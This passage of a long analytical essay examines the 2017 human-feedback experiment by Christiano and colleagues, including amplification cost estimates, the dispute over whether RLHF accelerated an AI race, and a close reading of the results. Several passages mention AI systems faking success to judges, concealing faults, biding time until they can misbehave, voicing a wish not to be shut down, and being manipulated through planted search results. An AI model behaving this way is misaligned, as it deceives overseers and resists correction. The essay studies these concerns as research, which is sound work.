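A call means running the agent or the overseer once. The training slowdown covers the extra practice an agent needs because its reward is learned and because it must also learn to behave well in unusual situations. The product in brackets is the cost of the judgements. As an outcome he would be happy with, Christiano gave

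10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%.

Here the overseer costs a thousand times as much as the agent but judges only one action in 10,000. Its judgements therefore add 10 percent to the cost of running the agent, and the slowdown adds another 10 percent.

These were hopes, and Christiano was unsure of every term. He mentioned one overseer call per hundred agent calls as another possible rate, and he did not know whether an amplified overseer would cost a hundred, a thousand or a million times as much as the agent. Keeping his 10 percent for the slowdown, the formula gives very different results across that range:

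| How often the overseer judges | Overseer costs 100 times as much as the agent | 1,000 times as much | 1,000,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action in 100 | 110% | 1,010% | about 1,000,000% |
| 1 action in 10,000 | 11% | 20% | 10,010% |
| 1 action in 10 million | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Even the cheapest of these overseers more than doubles the cost of training if it judges one action in 100. A more thoughtful overseer is affordable only if the agent can learn from proportionally fewer judgements. Christiano therefore put feedback efficiency early in his programme. An experiment with an unaided person can show how few judgements an agent needs on some tasks, but not what an amplified overseer would cost.

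The formula also leaves out the extra training required if the process needs a sequence of agents, each trained separately. Ten agents could require ten times as much training as one. Christiano thought that earlier agents might need much less training than later ones. If each took a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier ones together would add only 25 percent to the last one's training time (20 percent, plus 4, plus 0.8, and so on). Training a single agent throughout would avoid this extra training.

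He cared about these percentages because of competition. If aligned AI cost far more than ordinary AI, those willing to take the greatest risks would build the most efficient systems, and only broad agreement among companies and countries could prevent that. He ultimately wanted the overhead's share of the total to shrink towards zero as the underlying algorithms improved.

### Christiano's account in 2023

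In 2023 Christiano described the experiment as an attempt to remove a practical objection. He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for "boring reasons". They therefore took little interest in the problems he considered fundamental. One is that people may be unable to tell whether an action will have good consequences. Another is that an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to get away with behaving badly, then change too suddenly for anyone to correct it. He hoped amplification and other methods would deal with such problems, but said nobody could build those methods until learning from expensive feedback was feasible.

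His first idea was to use only synthetic feedback to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

That detail fits the view that the experiment was groundwork. If the main question is how few judgements an agent needs, a synthetic oracle can largely answer it. Using human judges also tests whether the method copes with people's mistakes and inconsistencies. According to Christiano, it made the result more convincing too, which mattered if the purpose was to draw researchers towards harder problems.

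He recalled planning a version with language models for the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype for around the end of that year. He wrote that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

He also gave more general reasons for starting with the simple method. Researchers can predict how training on human judgements will fail, but he argued that they learn more by building such a system and watching it fail. It is also hard to persuade most people to work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has implemented. Finally, he thought that much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from human feedback needed far too much data. Even a failed experiment would have been useful, because finding out whether it did would help researchers choose what to work on.

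Texts from the time support parts of this account. *Efficient feedback* already treats cost as an obstacle to research, and the texts of January and March 2017 connect reward learning to amplification. The 2017 paper also justifies its method largely on grounds of cost. The claims about what other researchers believed before 2017 and what Amodei said about synthetic feedback come from Christiano's memory.

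### Who held this view

The 2017 paper never mentions amplification. Christiano and colleagues proposed making the method more efficient and extending it to more tasks. In the long run they wanted learning from preferences to be no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values. That goal is consistent with amplification, but also with many other plans.

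One of the paper's conclusions even points away from amplification. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" states that further savings in human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing now cost about as much as the contractors' time. This holds for a judge who answers in a few seconds. If the overseer cost a thousand times as much, feedback would again make up nearly all of the expense, and further savings would be very valuable. The researchers were evidently thinking about the experiment they had run, not about a costlier overseer.

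Christiano has not directly explained the omission. His 2023 remark about unpersuasive appeals to speculative problems suggests one reason, since the paper was for a machine learning conference where few readers would have known of amplification. But this is an inference, and a paper by six people need not set out its first author's plans.

Jan Leike, the second author, had a different follow-up in mind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, proposes recursive reward modeling as a way to create agents that behave as their users intend. People first use reward models to train agents on tasks they can judge, then use those agents to help judge harder tasks. This closely resembles amplification, but Leike later wrote that when he and his colleagues developed the idea, they understood amplification as something quite different, imitating an expert's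 reasoning. When asked how the two programmes were related, Leike was not entirely sure and referred the question to Christiano.

Christiano replied that amplification was a very general framework. It needs one procedure that makes an agent more capable and another that trains an efficient agent from a stronger but slower expert. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this description, though he understood that DeepMind had reached it mostly independently. He added that he had meant the framework mainly as a tool for analysis, not as a claim to ownership of the research area.

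This reply partly helps his case, because two groups separately planned to build AI-assisted oversight on top of learned rewards, which suggests that the 2017 method was a natural foundation for it. But a definition this broad makes the view hard to refute, because almost any later work in which AI helps people judge AI would count as the next step.

According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on both human feedback and recursive reward modeling. He then moved to OpenAI in early 2021 and took over Christiano's team.

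The evidence for Amodei's view dates from 2018, a year after the experiment. He co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification and another on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled that the thinking at OpenAI in 2018 was that human feedback wasn't quite going to work, but that debate and amplification would go beyond it. He probably already saw the experiment as a beginning in 2017, though his recollection concerns the later year. The view that the experiment was a step towards amplification is therefore well documented for Christiano, probable for Amodei and doubtful for Leike, and the evidence does not support attributing it to all six authors.

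### Testing the argument

Put together from these texts, the argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to judge very capable AI only with help from other AI, and each judgement made this way will be expensive.
2. Agents must therefore learn from few judgements compared with the amount of practice they get.
3. In 2017 nobody had shown that modern deep reinforcement learning could do this, and the doubt discouraged work on more ambitious methods.
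4. Success with an unaided person is evidence about costlier overseers too, because the learning system receives the same kind of answer from both.

If all four premises hold, the experiment was a useful first step even though people could judge a backflip without help. Christiano's harshest critics reject the first premise because they think this kind of oversight can't work for very capable AI, with or without assistance. He has conceded that this would be a powerful argument against the research if it were true, because most of the benefits would then not be real, but he did not think anyone had shown that it was true.

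The second premise seems to hold as long as people or expensive systems do the judging, but it doesn't follow that agents must learn through a reward model. Christiano's slides list imitation learning as another way for the expert to train the first agent. Later designs for amplification include versions in which the AI learns to reproduce the answers a person with AI assistants would give. Those versions don't need a reward model fitted to comparisons. Christiano wrote in 2023 that imitation worked nearly as well for the commercial language models of the time.

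*Efficient feedback* contains a partial reply. Besides noting the drawbacks of copying people's answers, Christiano pointed out that imitation in complex settings may also require people to keep answering questions during training. A program that has learned from examples makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the examples don't cover, so someone has to show it what to do there. The scarcity of human judgement is then a problem for imitation too. This reply defends the general lesson that systems must learn from few expert answers, but it gives less support to the particular technique, which an amplification project based on imitation could do without.

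The evidence for the third premise is mixed. The published record confirms that earlier work had not reached this scale, but Christiano's claim about discouragement depends on his report of conversations.

Christiano has also described a weakness in this view. Replying to critics in 2023, he wrote that most of the work meant to follow the simple method had not gone well with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seemed to have started working only with later models. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop the simple method and spent the time on something else. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. He and his colleagues had also discussed the possibility that future models would predict human judgements well enough without specially collected data. In that case, feedback would have come to require little human effort even without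 their work, and the 2017 experiment would have saved some years at most. He answered that doing the work early had let researchers start sooner on what came next.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. In the March 2017 plan, the overseer might deliberate for an hour, about 900 times as long. At an hour per comparison, one training run on a robot task with 700 comparisons would take more than four months of full-time work, and one on an Atari game with 5,500 comparisons would take nearly three years.

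Christiano expected AI to supply some of this time. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that an unaided person can train the system at the beginning, because the person is still more capable than the system. As the AI approaches human ability, the person starts to use several copies of it as assistants. By the end of training, the copies do most of the overseeing and the person's role is minimal. He has also written that the human isn't really essential to the method. The hour in his example would then take less of a person's time, and the cost of a judgement would be mainly the cost of computing.

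That answers the objection about wages better than the one about numbers. The formula also depends on how many judgements the agent needs, and the experiment measured this only for goals that are easy to recognise. A reward model can learn from a few thousand choices that the ball should go past the opponent's paddle. A verdict on a city plan depends on traffic, housing, money and what residents will want in thirty years, so a reward model might need far more examples to predict such verdicts. In March 2017 Christiano hoped that the extra learning required for alignment would not grow in proportion to the complexity of the task. He called it plausible but far from certain that the overhead of this learning would shrink as algorithms improved. The experiment could not settle the matter because its games and simple robots had only simple goals.

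In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, Christiano also argued that even if amplification was not the answer to AI safety, its subproblems were likely to overlap with ones that would matter later. Learning from a few expensive judgements is a good candidate for such a subproblem, since debate and recursive reward modeling need it too. But if that is why the experiment mattered, it was groundwork for expensive oversight in general, much as in *Efficient feedback*, and its value no longer depends on amplification.

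## Two other views of its worth

People with no interest in amplification can value the 2017 method as a way to tell a machine what to do when nobody can write the goal in code. Its critics mostly accept that it is useful, and some think its usefulness made it harmful.

### A way to set goals

In the introduction to their paper, Christiano and colleagues argued mainly on practical grounds. A robot learning to clean a table or scramble an egg, for example, needs a reward calculated from its sensor readings, and it is hard to say which readings mean that an egg is well scrambled. The researchers wanted a method that worked when people could only recognise the right behaviour, that non-experts could use, that scaled to large problems and that took little of the teacher's time. The last two aims matter to anyone planning an expensive overseer. But a way for non-experts to teach goals they can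 only recognise would be useful even if nobody ever built such an overseer.

The two laboratories publicly made the same case. OpenAI said that removing the need to write goal functions was a step towards safe AI. Leike and colleagues stressed that people with no technical experience could do the teaching. They also pointed out that a person who keeps judging throughout training can notice and correct unwanted behaviour.

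Besides the backflip, the team taught two behaviours that no existing score rewarded. A simulated robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a game that gives points for overtaking, the agent learned to stay level with other cars much of the time after about 1,300 comparisons, though it had trouble when the background changed.

These behaviours are the best evidence for the practical view, but the researchers judged all of them, and the backflip, themselves. No layperson therefore taught a machine a new goal in the experiment, although Leike and colleagues included backflips among the things that half an hour of a non-expert's feedback could teach. A layperson could probably have taught a backflip, since anyone can recognise one, but an expert may know better which clumsy early attempts to encourage.

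In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei suggested practical uses in tasks where rewards are hard to quantify, such as driving, organising events, writing and technical support. He said the results so far covered only very simple environments. To save human time, he proposed richer feedback, for example through comments in ordinary language or by letting a person point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

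Amodei and Christiano also defended the work on the forum LessWrong, where a reader had complained that the system depended on many unexplained settings. Christiano answered that this mattered little if the aim was to make working AI also do what people want, because designers could copy the settings it already used. Amodei explained that the team had deliberately added human feedback to a standard system and changed little else.

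This is a strength in a tool for setting goals, because designers don't have to give up a capable system to get one that people can direct. It also helps to explain the later criticism, since a company with a capable system that is hard to direct needs the same tool before it can sell that system.

### Following users as a form of alignment

By 2022 OpenAI was applying the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained on human-written answers and then on human comparisons. They argued that GPT-3 was misaligned because it had learned to predict the next word on a web page, whereas its users wanted it to follow their instructions helpfully and safely. They considered it alignment work to bring a model closer to its users' intentions, including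 unstated ones such as not wanting false answers. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT had become the default for developers who used its models, and credited its own alignment research.

Ouyang and colleagues drew lessons for safety from this. The extra training took a small fraction of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Once they had adjusted the procedure, it also only slightly reduced the model's performance on other tasks. They thought this was important because developers might not adopt a safety technique that made their models worse. Paying customers also revealed faults that researchers would have missed. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues reported that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models, which public benchmarks had not shown.

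OpenAI did not present this as a complete solution. Leike told Fortune (2022) that InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow instructions or produced toxic text. It also followed instructions so well that someone could easily make it more racist or sexist. Ouyang and colleagues thought this readiness to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

They also acknowledged that the method does not determine whose wishes a model should follow. InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its hired labellers, the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions and the customers who supplied the requests. The people who eventually use a product may want something different from what these groups want. For example, a customer might want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which may not be good for them.

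OpenAI did not expect human feedback alone to be enough for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It called the method "a core building block" for the proposals it found most promising, including amplification. The company therefore valued the method both as a product technique and as groundwork for those proposals. Someone who holds only the practical view can value it just as a product technique, because a model that follows instructions is useful whether or not the proposals succeed.

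### The charge that it sped up a race

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, set out the opposing case in comments on Christiano's 2023 account of his motives. He guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited at least half of this impact to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

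Christiano disagreed about the cause. He pointed out that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3. OpenAI had also designed ChatGPT to talk with ordinary people and made it easy to try, so the public suddenly noticed several years of progress. He thought that supervised training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and that the gap between what people believed and what the models could do would have closed by GPT-4's release at the latest. He allowed that one could reasonably consider the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision, but that judgement is about launching a product and need not extend to the research behind it.

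The available comparisons give both views some support. OpenAI offered two models in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and used RLHF only for the second. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. However, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, so the alternative to RLHF also relied on people judging the model's outputs. The two models' training data may also have differed in other ways.

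In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the RLHF model to the supervised baseline about 73 percent of the time. But the RLHF model had started as a supervised model and then received a great deal of further human feedback, so we can't tell from this result what the same effort would have achieved if the labellers had spent it writing more good answers.

In 2026, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher sided with Habryka in *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the safety field. The researcher cites the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger, and describes the larger model as having received supervised training. It was the ordinary GPT-3, so the comparison shows the value of human-written answers and RLHF together, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks.

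#### Bing's "Sydney"

A possible test came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began sending users hostile and erratic messages. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took the episode as evidence that the next best method after RLHF produced something no company could profitably sell. He offered to bet that Sydney's failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with supervised training alone.

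Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways text-davinci-002 did not. Sydney also searched the web, and some users tried to manipulate it by planting material in its search results. These differences make Sydney a poor test of RLHF, even if the guess about its training was right.

The episode exposes a weakness in Christiano's comparison. Two models can give similar answers to ordinary questions and still behave very differently when thousands of people try to provoke them. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the rare failures that such provocation brings out, and RLHF may have helped more with them than with average quality.

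#### Would others have done it?

Christiano believed that somebody would certainly have used RLHF once it mattered commercially. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman was also partly motivated by safety. Habryka wanted examples from organisations without links to OpenAI's early work, and wrote that the only capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI.

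DeepMind had used the method for Sparrow, a chatbot it described two months before ChatGPT appeared. Geoffrey Irving, who led that work, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's human feedback research. DeepMind's use of the method therefore contradicts Habryka's statement, but Irving's move supports Habryka's suspicion that the method had spread through a small group of safety researchers.

*What just happened?* also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy. He later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His account is good evidence that the method mattered to at least one major product, and it suggests that DeepMind's leadership would not have pursued it unprompted. It doesn't show how long another company would have taken, and a six-month delay would matter far less than a five-year one.

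#### How much faster?

Habryka's $10 billion began as a rough guess, which he later tried to check. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and assumed it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 percent of that amount. Christiano had first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable but accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. They still disagreed about how much time it represented.

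| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if the rise lasts one year |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect through investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

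The effects are how much sooner very powerful AI arrives. Habryka's estimates are larger because he expected the money ChatGPT drew in to go more directly toward artificial general intelligence, with perhaps three to five times the usual effect per dollar. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. After a report that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

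The table's first three estimates measure the effect of ChatGPT, not of the RLHF research. To estimate the effect of the research, we have to multiply them by RLHF's share of ChatGPT's success and then allow for what others would have done without the research. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's 8–16 weeks, the research's effect is 4–8 weeks, assuming nobody else would have supplied a similar method in time. The same calculation with Christiano's figures gives half a week to two weeks, though he thought RLHF's share was less than half.

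Christiano's estimate of a "few days" relates more directly to the research, but it also includes his work on training language models. He called it a wild guess, based on having sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. At 0.3 percent, he would have saved about four days over four years. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

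None of these figures isolates a possible indirect effect of the research. Christiano thought the strongest case against safety researchers concerned their part in building larger language models, which he separated from RLHF. *What just happened?* presents evidence that the two were connected. It quotes Amodei as saying in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. Irving recalled that when the early models failed to follow instructions, the researchers decided to make them stronger. If the wish to study human feedback helped motivate GPT-2 and GPT-3, the research may have sped up AI through those models as well as through ChatGPT. But Amodei had other reasons to build them, and nobody has estimated how much this one contributed.

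#### Was speeding it up harmful?

Christiano also doubted that slowing AI in this way would make it safer. He argued that if developers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly when they discovered their mistake. He expected most useful safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so he thought rapid progress during that period would be especially bad. He compared making AI less responsive to its users with lobbying against a simpler tax code so that people would resent taxes more.

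*What just happened?* argues that this kind of argument is far too easy to make. Supporters of almost any advance can say it uses up progress that would otherwise come later, as long as they assume that something else will eventually limit the pace. Normally, earlier work lets people do more later. The essay also notes that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. That weighs against the idea that early progress would leave less room for rapid growth later, but the figure can't show how investors would have behaved if they had discovered the technology's potential all at once.

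### The charge that safety researchers should have left it to others

Someone who thinks RLHF did little harm may still regard it as a poor use of scarce safety research. A contributor to an online discussion described this argument without endorsing it. Companies, the argument goes, will train AI on human feedback anyway because they want useful products. Safety researchers worry about AI because they think such training won't be enough, so on this view they should work on whatever it fails to solve.

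One answer in the same discussion was that researchers need a good version of ordinary human feedback as a baseline to tell whether a more ambitious method improves on it. Early work on human feedback could also draw laboratories away from easy automated rewards, which might be worse than human feedback. Both reasons depend on researchers using the result for further safety work, but not on amplification succeeding.

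Another commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they were responsible for the harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter even if it would have happened eventually. This is true, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If the 2017 experiment brought RLHF forward by two years, it brought forward both the safety research that needed it and the products that used it.

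His best answer is that safety researchers had the method while language models were still too weak for it to matter commercially, so they could use it in the early years, before companies did. But because most of the follow-up work went poorly with GPT-3, the head start was worth less than he had hoped.

*What just happened?* adds that safety-minded researchers led the early use of RLHF on language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Many of them justified their work by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. If that someone was usually another safety-minded researcher with the same justification, these researchers could have agreed to hold back, at least for a time. This argument is weaker for companies with no interest in safety, since they would probably have copied the method once it was profitable.

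### The charge that it hides problems

Training on human approval removes behaviour that looks bad to the judge. Critics worry that it leaves behaviour that looks fine but isn't, as when a robot in the 2017 experiment only appeared to grasp an object. They also fear that developers will feel too safe and, without visible failures, have no reason to look for deeper solutions.

Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without this training. They can also deliberately use a weak judge and check the result with a stronger one, which makes RLHF a good way to produce realistic examples of deception. He doubted that companies faced with a visible fault would turn to fundamental research. He thought they would use RLHF later or find a cruder way to cover it up.

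InstructGPT illustrates both sides. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, it produced about 25 percent less toxic output than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model easier to steer without removing its ability to produce abuse, and someone who tested it only with requests for respectful text might have missed this. But the researchers found the problem with fairly simple tests and published it. Faults that a model has learned to conceal from its judges are the more serious worry, and a test for toxic language reveals little about them.

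Some critics also claimed that RLHF is more dangerous than training a model to imitate people. They argued that a model trained only to predict human text stays close to what people write, whereas RLHF distorts the model in ways nobody understands. As evidence, they cited a drop in the variety of text-davinci-002's answers. OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, so the drop showed only that supervised training can also reduce variety. Critics also cited an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF gave answers expressing a wish not to be shut down, but large models without RLHF gave much the same answers. Christiano thought the difference in safety was probably small, though he wanted experiments to settle the question.

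### Facts and values in the dispute

A company could measure fairly directly how much RLHF improved chatbots. It could train two copies of the same model with equal amounts of human labour, one by supervised methods and one by RLHF, and assign users to them at random behind the same interface. It could then measure how many people kept using each one and how badly each failed under deliberate abuse. This would not recreate the market of 2022, but it would provide a fair comparison to replace arguments about Sydney.

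How soon others would have adopted RLHF is also a factual question, and project records from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind could help answer it by showing whether anyone without links to OpenAI's early team was working on RLHF before ChatGPT. To test whether RLHF hides problems, researchers could plant known faults in several models, apply RLHF to half of them and see whether investigators who don't know which models received it find fewer faults in that half. It is much harder to establish how ChatGPT affected when powerful AI will arrive, because nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT.

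Even perfect answers to these questions would leave parts of the dispute unresolved. People who value RLHF as a practical tool count better products as a benefit in themselves. Someone who expects powerful AI to kill everyone may give that benefit almost no weight against a few lost weeks. Ouyang and colleagues ask whose preferences a model should follow, which is partly a question of fairness, so measuring those preferences more accurately can't settle it.

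Christiano and *What just happened?* also judge conduct by different standards. Christiano weighs speeding up AI by a few days against what researchers learned. The essay's author is not confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world, but objects that people who set out to make AI safe helped start a race and have rarely given a frank account of it. On this view, researchers should choose as though many others will follow their example, even when their own contribution seems small.

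A researcher who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that restricting which questions scientists may ask is contrary to scientific progress. The researcher also said that a more detailed and convincing version of parts of the criticism could lead them to change their career plans substantially.

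## Did it make human oversight cheap?

The method needed little human time for the simulated robots and most of the Atari games. Between half an hour and five hours of quick judgements could replace a programmed reward over millions of steps of practice. It is less clear whether the method can also work when each judgement takes an expert an hour, as Christiano's plans required.

### The robot tasks

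On each standard task, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on the true reward, some on comparisons from the synthetic oracle and one on comparisons from people. They then measured every agent by the true reward.

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart, which was about as hard as the tasks in earlier research, to walking on four legs. Each human run used 700 comparison labels, and the oracle runs used 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 labels, the agents came close to those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, but they improved less steadily. Human labels ranged from half as useful as oracle labels to equally useful, depending on the task.

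On one task, Ant, human feedback worked much better than the oracle's. Ant is a four-legged robot that has to move to the right, but the contractors' instructions were to prefer clips where it stood upright and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. A robot that has learned to stand can learn to walk more easily, so these choices took the agent through an easier first stage, which researchers call reward shaping. The programmed reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

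With 1,400 oracle labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This surprised Christiano and colleagues, who suggested that the reward model had also shaped the reward. It learns to give positive reward to whatever usually comes just before a high reward, so the agent finds out sooner that its actions are leading to one. OpenAI's videos of the model's predictions are consistent with this, since the predicted reward rose before the agent scored in games such as Breakout and Pong.

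A NIPS reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues thought an agent should do strictly worse with the oracle's answers than with the true reward, because the answers come entirely from that reward. The reviewer was right that the comparisons contain less information, but an algorithm can still learn faster from less information if it arrives earlier. The conference version offers two other, more mundane possible explanations, a change in the scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

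Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, much as Knox and colleagues later argued. That might explain why agents trained on human feedback sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true reward, but not why agents trained on the oracle's feedback did too, because the oracle only adds up the rewards in each clip.

### The Atari games

In Atari, each human run used 5,500 comparisons while the agent played for 50 million steps. The results were more mixed. (The paper's text gives the oracle runs 350, 700 or 1,400 labels here too. This is apparently a slip carried over from the robot tasks, since the results it goes on to describe used 3,300 or more.)

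The method worked best in Pong and BeamRider, where 3,300 oracle labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents with oracle labels learned more slowly but eventually came close to the results of training on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched those results, though the Space Invaders agent often passed the first level and the Breakout agent reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

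In most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 from the oracle, which means that imperfect labelling wasted about two-fifths of the contractors' effort. Some of this loss may be avoidable. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels could bunch together and cover only a narrow range of the agent's behaviour. Better scheduling would reduce this bunching, but it wouldn't prevent labelling mistakes.

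Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies, posed a different problem. With human labels the agent never got past the first level, but with oracle labels it eventually came close to the standard result. The learning algorithm could therefore handle the game, and the problem lay in the human judgements. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of Qbert might be confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, people can need more than two seconds of footage to judge play in even a simple video game.

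In Enduro, human feedback trained the agent better than the true score did. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, and the oracle's answers have the same weakness. The contractors gave the agent credit for catching up with other cars. It beat A3C, the algorithm that learned from the score, and Leike and colleagues described its play as superhuman. But it only matched DQN, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learned from the score without human help. The human labels therefore made up for a weakness of one algorithm but did not take the agent beyond what programmed rewards could achieve.

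Leike and colleagues also wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper describes the Breakout results more favorably, but the scores of 20 and 50 it reports came from oracle labels.

### How far to trust the human runs

The human results come from a single run per task, whereas the oracle results are averages of five runs per robot task and three per Atari game. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs with the same settings, and learned rewards made the robots' results even more variable. A single run therefore can't show whether a good result came from good labels or luck, so the estimate that human labels are between half as good and just as good as the oracle's is rough.

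One of the authors, rather than an outsider, judged Reacher and Cheetah because the team was short of time. On Hopper, one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule and the agent's progress became irregular. The repeated oracle runs are the best evidence that a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons are enough. The human runs show that real people's answers usually work nearly as well as the oracle's.

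The evidence for the three new behaviours is even weaker. Each took between 800 and about 1,300 comparisons. The authors supplied all the labels, and no true reward existed, so readers have to judge the results from videos. These results are good evidence that an hour of someone's time can produce a recognisable behaviour, but they don't show how often it would.

### How much of the agent's behaviour people saw

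The preprint's abstract says that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. The abstract by Christiano and colleagues on the NIPS website says about 0.1 percent, and so does DeepMind's announcement. The experiment had not changed in between, because the conference paper itself still says less than 1 percent. None of these texts shows a calculation, but the published settings are enough to make one for Atari:

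5,500 comparisons × 2 clips × 25 steps = 275,000 steps,

which is 0.55 percent of 50 million. "Less than 1 percent" is therefore correct, and 0.1 percent is too low if it means the share of play that people watched. It may be a round figure for the paper's conclusion that a learned reward cuts the need for human interaction by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of a thousand. The number of judgements gives a smaller share than the amount of footage. The contractors made one comparison for every 9,100 steps, or 0.011 percent.

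People had to see a larger share of the agent's practice to teach it the new behaviours. The backflip's 900 comparisons contained 45 minutes of clips, about 1 percent of the robot's 70 hours of practice. In the Enduro variant, the agent played for only 4 million frames, and people saw at least 1.6 percent of them.

These shares depend on how much the agent practises as well as on how much people work. If a better algorithm reached the same skill with the same labels and a tenth of the practice, the share would rise tenfold. Hours of human time are a more useful measure. At 15 steps a second, 50 million steps is about 926 hours of play. Watching all of it would take a person 23 working weeks of 40 hours, while the contractors spent about five hours. The method cut the human time by a factor of about 185.

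### What saved the labour

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to test them. They used oracle labels throughout, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The tests therefore measure how much an agent learns from each answer, but not how hard the questions would be for a person.

When the researchers replaced video clips with single frames on the robot tasks, performance fell so far that matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. The best clip length therefore depends on how long people take to compare clips, which is why the team had set it by judging time.

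In another test, the oracle reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons, which are also easier for people, worked much better than these scores on the robot tasks. This was true even though an exact total contains more information than a choice between two clips, and a program doesn't make the errors a person would make when scoring. The robot totals varied widely in size, which probably made them hard for the reward model to fit. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

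Since choosing questions by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing at random, most of the saving seems to have come from other parts of the design, namely the reward model itself, the use of clips and the decision to keep asking throughout training. (When the questions stopped early, one Pong agent learned to rally endlessly instead of scoring.)

### The cost in money

A footnote in the preprint compares the cost of labour and computing in the Atari experiments. The team rented a virtual machine with one graphics processor for about $700 a month and needed it for about a day per run, or about $25 a run. Labelling 5,000 pairs took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Labour was therefore 59 percent of the $61 total. These figures exclude the researchers' own time, and the contractors may have earned more than the minimum.

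These figures make it possible to check the experiment against Christiano's formula from March 2017, in which overhead is the training slowdown plus the overseer's rate of use times its relative cost. Neither the paper nor Christiano makes this calculation. With 5,000 labels for 50 million steps, the overseer judged 0.01 percent of steps, exactly the rate he had hoped for. One judgement cost $36 / 5,000, or 0.72 cents. One agent step cost $25 / 50,000,000, or 0.00005 cents. A judgement was therefore 14,400 times as expensive as a step, and

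0.01% × 14,400 = 144%.

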